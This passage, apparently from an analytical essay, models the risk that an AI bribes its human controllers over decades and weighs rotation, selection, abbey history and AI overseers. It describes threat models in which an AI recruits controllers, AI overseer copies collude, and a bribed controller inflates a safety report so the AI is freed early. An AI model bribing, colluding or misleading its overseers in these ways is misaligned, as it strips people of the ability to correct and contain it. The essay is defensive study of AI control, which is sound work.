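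Some experimental evidence supports rotation. In a laboratory bribery game published in 2004, the economist Klaus Abbink gave officials a new partner in every round, and bribes fell by almost half compared with fixed partners. Bribery relies on trust, which is hard to build with a stranger. But moving controllers between shifts would achieve little if they worked with the same AI on each one, or if copies of the AI shared what they had learned about the controllers. To get the benefit Abbink found, a company would have to move people to a different system that had no information about them.

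Rotation also has drawbacks. A new manager doesn't know what a controller was like five years ago, and the Army lost sight of Nidal Hasan partly because each base threw away its candid notes on him when he moved. Hiring a replacement from outside also risks bringing in someone susceptible. It therefore seems better to rotate trusted people among partners and systems than to replace them often, and to have each manager overlap with the next long enough to pass on what they have noticed.

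## Risk over many generations of staff

Control with no end date involves far more people than a company employs at any one time. Suppose 500 people at a company could release its AI, and they stay for five years on average. About 100 leave each year, so the company needs about 10,000 replacements over a century. If 1 in 10,000 people is susceptible, the chance of at least one susceptible person is 5% among the first 500 and 65% among all 10,500.

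The company hires 100 people a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being susceptible, so the hazard from new staff is 1% a year. If this hazard stays constant, the chance of failure is 63% over a century and over 99.9% over 1,000 years. (The 65% figure also includes the original staff.) These figures assume that the AI makes a believable offer to every susceptible person and that nobody reports it first.

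### Hazards that fall

If the hazard is instead 1% a year for the first decade and halves each decade after that, the chance of failure over all time is about 18%, and more than half of that risk falls in the first decade.

If the hazards in successive years are h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, the chance of getting through n years without a failure is

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

If no single year is certain to bring failure, this product stays above zero forever if and only if the hazards have a finite sum. In the halving example, they add up to 20%. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a statistical review of human lifespans, gives the same condition and notes that statisticians sometimes call the share that never fails the "cure fraction".

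Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, studied how anything from computer data to a civilisation could last indefinitely. He measures total risk in "years at risk", the number of years at the initial hazard that would be equally dangerous. A hazard that halves every decade amounts to 20 years at risk. If it starts at 1% a year, keeping control forever is about as risky as keeping it for 20 years at a constant 1%.

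| Hazard per year | Chance of failure in 100 years | In 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Constant 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 1% in the first decade, a half of that in the second, a third in the third, and so on | 25% | 41% | 100% |
| 1%, halving every decade | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 1%, halving every decade, plus a constant 0.1% | 26% | 70% | 100% |

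In the third row, the hazard falls forever, but so slowly that failure is still certain eventually. That can be a weak reason for worry, because the chance of failure takes about 5,700 years to reach 50%. For the next few centuries, the size of the hazard matters more than whether its sum over all time is finite.

The last row shows the effect of a small constant risk. Eubanks describes someone who stores data on one hard drive, adds another drive each year and replaces any that break. Even if each drive has a 50% chance of failing in a given year, the data have a 29% chance of lasting forever, provided the drives fail independently. But if there is also any constant chance that something destroys all the drives at once, the data will eventually be lost. A lab could similarly require approval from more and more independent people, but this would not remove a constant risk that the AI persuades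 all of them with the same argument.

Having many labs may not help either. Eubanks's data survive as long as one copy does, but humanity might lose control if even one lab did. Ten labs with a hazard of 0.1% each would have a combined hazard of about 1%.

### Fixed traits and passing states

The calculation for 10,500 people treats susceptibility as a fixed trait that each person either has or lacks when they arrive, so each new arrival is another chance of getting someone susceptible. The engineer in the first section, whose price was always $316 million, fits this model.

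Susceptibility could also be a temporary state that anyone might enter, as when an operator falls into debt. The risk then depends on the total number of years people spend in the posts. A company with 500 posts has 50,000 person-years of exposure in a century, however often it replaces its staff. The next table covers two cases, one in which 1 in 10,000 people has the fixed trait, and one in which each person has a 1 in 50,000 chance per year of entering the temporary state and accepting an offer.

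| Average stay | People in a century | Risk if susceptibility is a fixed trait | Risk if it is a passing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 25,500 | 92% | 63% |
| 5 years | 10,500 | 65% | 63% |
| 10 years | 5,500 | 42% | 63% |
| 20 years | 3,000 | 26% | 63% |

Keeping staff longer reduces the risk from a fixed trait, because the company hires fewer new people, but it doesn't change the risk from a passing state. A company that doesn't know which model is right therefore has some reason to prefer long service, unless its staff tend to drift towards betrayal as they age, as the reviewer in the last section did.

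The models also differ in what we can infer from a refusal. If susceptibility is fixed and every current controller has refused the best offer the AI can make, only new staff or a better offer can add to the risk. If susceptibility is a passing state, someone who refused an offer last year might accept the same offer this year.

In principle, records of betrayal could show which model fits better. Suppose two agencies each have 1,000 posts for 30 years, and people stay for 3 years at the first and 15 years at the second. The first employs about 11,000 people over that time and the second about 3,000. The first should have nearly four times as many betrayals if susceptibility is a fixed trait, but about the same number if it is a passing state. Researchers would need roughly 20 betrayals to tell these predictions apart with reasonable confidence, so they would probably have to combine records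 from many agencies. They would also have to allow for morale, since people may leave an agency quickly for the same reasons they betray it.

The timing of betrayals could also help show whether susceptibility is a fixed trait or a passing state. If it is a fixed trait and people receive offers soon after they arrive, most betrayals should happen early in their service. Passing states would spread betrayals more evenly. Many recent American spies began spying late, which seems to favour passing states, but some of them may have been willing for years before they met a buyer. A controller who works with an AI every day would not have to wait for a buyer, so records from AI companies might be easier to interpret.

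### What could lower the hazard

The company could lower the hazard by having fewer posts. If it cut its 500 posts to 10 and people still stayed for five years, it would need only two new people a year. The risk would be 2% over a century and 18% over 1,000 years. That is a big improvement, but a company can't keep halving the number of posts, so the hazard eventually stops falling.

Better selection has the same limit if it improves only once. A new test that removed 80% of susceptible applicants would cut the hazard from 1% to 0.2%. The risk would then be 18% over a century, the same as the risk over all time when the hazard keeps halving, but 86% over 1,000 years. To keep the total hazard finite, the company would have to keep finding better tests or safeguards.

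An industry can keep getting safer for decades. Air travel has become roughly twice as safe each decade since the late 1960s, according to MIT News. Per boarding, passengers are now about 39 times safer than in 1968–77.

Airlines could learn from many crashes because none of them ended aviation. AI companies may lack this advantage, since the first serious loss of control might be irreversible. The airline figures also measure the risk to one passenger. If the number of flights had doubled every decade while each flight became twice as safe, the chance of a crash somewhere in the world would have stayed the same. Similarly, an AI company's total risk falls only if the risk per controller falls faster than the number of controllers grows.

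Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress may raise the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe in the short run but typically lowers the total risk. They reason that society spends less time at each level of technology and that richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety. The point about wealth could also apply to controllers, since a rich company can afford more reviewers and better monitoring if it chooses to pay for them.

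Technical safeguards could reduce the risk more than any of these measures if they prevented any person acting alone from releasing the AI. Their effect is hard to predict because the AI they must contain will keep changing too.

### What could raise the hazard

The AI may be able to offer larger bribes each year. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models an extinction risk that grows as AI makes society richer. In one version, the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so steady exponential growth in consumption raises it by the same amount each year. If the hazard from bribery behaved this way, starting at 0.1% a year and rising by 0.1 percentage points each decade, the risk over a century would be 42%, compared with 10% if the hazard stayed at 0.1% a year.

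In another version, the hazard rises towards a ceiling, as the hazard from bribery should if most people's wants are limited. Limited wants can stop the hazard from growing without making it fall, and the sum of a constant hazard over unlimited time is infinite. So even if the first position is right about the typical person, control could still fail over a long enough period.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a method of accident analysis to AI and draws on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. She found that control systems often degrade because organisations become complacent when nothing goes wrong, or because the people in charge have an outdated picture of the system they control. Weaknesses build up until an event exposes several at once. Leveson warns against addressing only the event that set off the accident. A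 company that caught a bribed controller, for instance, should also ask why nobody had noticed that the second signature had become a formality. Regular audits can find such weaknesses before anyone exploits them.

According to The Straits Times, Britain's AI Security Institute believes, though it is "highly uncertain", that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) predicts that economic and strategic pressure will give AI systems more resources and permissions over time. Each new permission could give someone who had little power over the AI enough control to be worth bribing.

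Compromised people may choose their own successors. Suppose a manager fills 25 posts during her five years in the job. If she chooses honestly and 1 in 10,000 applicants is susceptible, the chance that she appoints at least one susceptible person is 0.25%. If she is working for the AI and favours applicants who are 20 times as likely to be susceptible, the chance is 5%, and it could be much higher if the AI told her whom to look for.

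She could also defeat a rule that requires several people by appointing two such people to the same fixed pair, one this year and the other three years later. Hiring decisions therefore need the same protection as the release of the AI. For instance, the company could have people from an unrelated team choose new controllers.

### Institutions that lasted for centuries

Benedictine abbeys are among the few organisations that have tried to keep the same standards for a thousand years. *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (Rost, Inauen and colleagues, 2008) covers every abbey of monks known to have existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. The 150 foundations in the study, including abbeys that closed early, lasted 463 years on average.

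| What happened to the abbey | Share |
|---|---|
| Outside events, such as the Reformation or the state's seizure of church property, closed it | 53% |
| It failed through mismanagement, including poor discipline and insolvency | 13% |
| It failed through a loss of control, including hostile takeover | 7% |
| It became a collegiate church, where members could own property | 6% |
| It closed voluntarily | 4% |
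| It still exists | 17% |

Rost and colleagues attribute 40 abbey closures to problems with the people inside: mismanagement, loss of control, or conversion to a church with looser rules. Over roughly 69,000 abbey-years, that is about a 1 in 1,700 chance per year. At that rate, an abbey would have a 6% chance of closing for one of these reasons within a century and a 44% chance within 1,000 years.

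The most recent of these failures was in 1862. The long gap since then is weak evidence that the failure rate fell, though Rost and colleagues see it as consistent with better governance. Only about 25 of the abbeys still exist, and even at the old rate, the chance of no failures in the 146 years to 2008 would have been roughly 1 in 8.

Monks normally join one abbey for life, which helps if unreliability is a fixed trait. Over 463 years, an abbey with 50 monks at a time would need about 630 monks if each stayed for 40 years, and about 4,700 if each stayed for five. Rost and colleagues put more weight on the abbeys' shared values, the monks' right to take part in decisions, and supervision by outside bodies within the order. Their study didn't compare the abbeys with similar communities that lacked these features, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

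The comparison with AI is also imperfect because an abbey can survive a greedy monk. Some abbots and monks enriched themselves, and whole abbeys lived in luxury for a time, but the order kept returning to Saint Benedict's rule. The figures measure how often the whole institution failed, while the "one exception" argument is about how often any one member does.

American law assumes much less stability. The US nuclear regulator requires owners of certain radioactive waste sites to control access and monitor the site, but its rules do not allow anyone to rely on these controls for more than 100 years after the owner takes over. This limit is a cautious planning rule, not a measurement of how long institutions last, but it is a useful example for AI because it makes designers plan for a time when nobody is guarding the site.

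### What a clean record can show

An AI company can learn even less from ten years without a betrayal than the nuclear forces can from decades without an unauthorised launch. If the risk of betrayal were 1% a year, the company would still have a 90% chance of going ten years without one. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a paper about living in space, warns that a successful decade-long prototype does not by itself show that a settlement would be safe for a century. Its design example is a 99% chance of surviving 100 years, which requires an annual risk of about 1 in 10,000. A company would need about 30,000 years without a betrayal to show with 95% confidence that its risk was that low.

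The paper's alternative is to split the risk into parts that engineers can test. If a dangerous event happens once a decade and designers will accept harm from it once in 10,000 years, the safeguards may fail in at most 1 in 1,000 of those events. If an AI made one serious attempt a decade to recruit a controller, the same target would allow at most 1 in 1,000 attempts to succeed. A company would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure to be confident of meeting that limit. Running those trials is much more feasible than waiting 30,000 years, although a company can't easily imitate an offer from a superintelligent AI. It would also have to test for failures with a shared cause, such as a software fault that disabled several safeguards at once.

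### Breaches that people can undo

This section has so far counted a single betrayal as the end of human control, but people could recover from many breaches. For example, a controller might copy the AI to an outside server that the company then finds and shuts down. If the chance of a breach is 1% a year and 1 in 10 breaches is permanent, the risk of permanently losing control over a century is about 10% instead of 63%. People can also learn from each breach they survive, as airlines did from crashes.

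*The Loss of Control Playbook* separates "bounded" loss of control, which people can eventually contain at great cost, from "strict" loss of control, which is permanent. It reviewed 130 works, assessed 40 scenarios, and found that the scenarios with concrete details were mostly bounded. This doesn't show how likely each kind is, because writers may find it easier to describe a disaster that someone survives.

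People also have to notice a breach before they can undo it. The *Playbook* warns that a society can lose control so gradually that nobody can say when it happened. An AI that had bribed one controller might spend years collecting money and allies before it did anything visible. A company should therefore judge how recoverable a breach is by how quickly it would find out.

The *Playbook* goes further and argues that once a capable AI has enough access to cause a loss of control, most paths eventually lead to one. It concludes that unless the chance of a malfunction is zero, "every deployment is a roll of the dice". This is too strong, because repeated rolls make failure certain only if the chance of failure doesn't fall fast enough. A hazard that halves every decade never reaches zero, but it can leave an 82% chance of never failing. The *Playbook* is more convincing when it points out that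 any change in an AI's abilities or permissions changes the risk, since this makes it hard to keep a hazard falling for long.

### Unequal access and AI overseers

The 65% figure also assumes that all 500 posts are equally dangerous. Suppose that only 20 of them give someone the power to release the AI, and that a susceptible person in any of the other 480 would manage to release it 1 time in 100. Over a century, the risk is then 4% from the 20 senior posts and 1% from the rest. These figures are far below 65%, but they hold only while the company limits access in practice as strictly as its written rules do.

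A company could also replace its controllers with AI overseers. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists ageing and death among past causes of instability in institutions. An AI overseer does not age or retire, and it has no debts or sick children.

If one copy of an AI overseer would help the AI it oversees, the other copies probably would too, so requiring several of 500 copies to agree would add little protection. Each new version of the overseer also adds risk. Nobody knows how likely a version is to side with the AI it oversees, but if a new version is introduced every year and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, the risk that at least one does over a century is about 10%. If the chance is 1 in 100, the risk is about 63%.

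Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document the company uses to train its models, asks Claude not to collude with other AIs, including copies of itself, in unsafe behavior. It also says that training may give a model flawed values without the model being aware of them. People would still have to train, update and switch off the AI overseers, and those people would be controllers too, perhaps few but each with a lot of power.

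### Control for a limited time

The total risk is much lower if people need to keep control only for a while. At a hazard of 1% a year, it is 5% over 5 years, 10% over 10 and 18% over 20.

The British prime minister's office wants humans always to keep control. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the present emphasis on human oversight suits a "critical period" and need not last "in perpetuity". Anthropic expects to give its models more freedom as research lets people verify that the models deserve it. For now, it wants Claude to accept correction somewhat more readily than would ultimately be ideal. It sets no date for these changes and doesn't say that oversight will end altogether.

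Freeing an AI ends the risk from bribed controllers, but the AI may turn out to be untrustworthy. Suppose people keep control for 10 years at a hazard of 1% a year and then free an AI that has a 20% chance of being dangerous. The total risk is 28%. If they wait another 10 years and research cuts the 20% to 5%, the total risk falls to 22%. In general, another year of control at this hazard reduces the total risk if it lowers the chance of freeing a dangerous AI by more than about one percentage point.

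If the company plans to end its control eventually, the AI could also ask a controller to make a safety report look better than it should, so that the company trusts the AI a year too early. A controller who would never release the AI in secret might agree to this. The misleading report would look like an ordinary error of judgement, and the company would then free the AI through its official process. The people who judge when an AI is ready for more freedom therefore need at least as much protection against bribery as the people who could release it.
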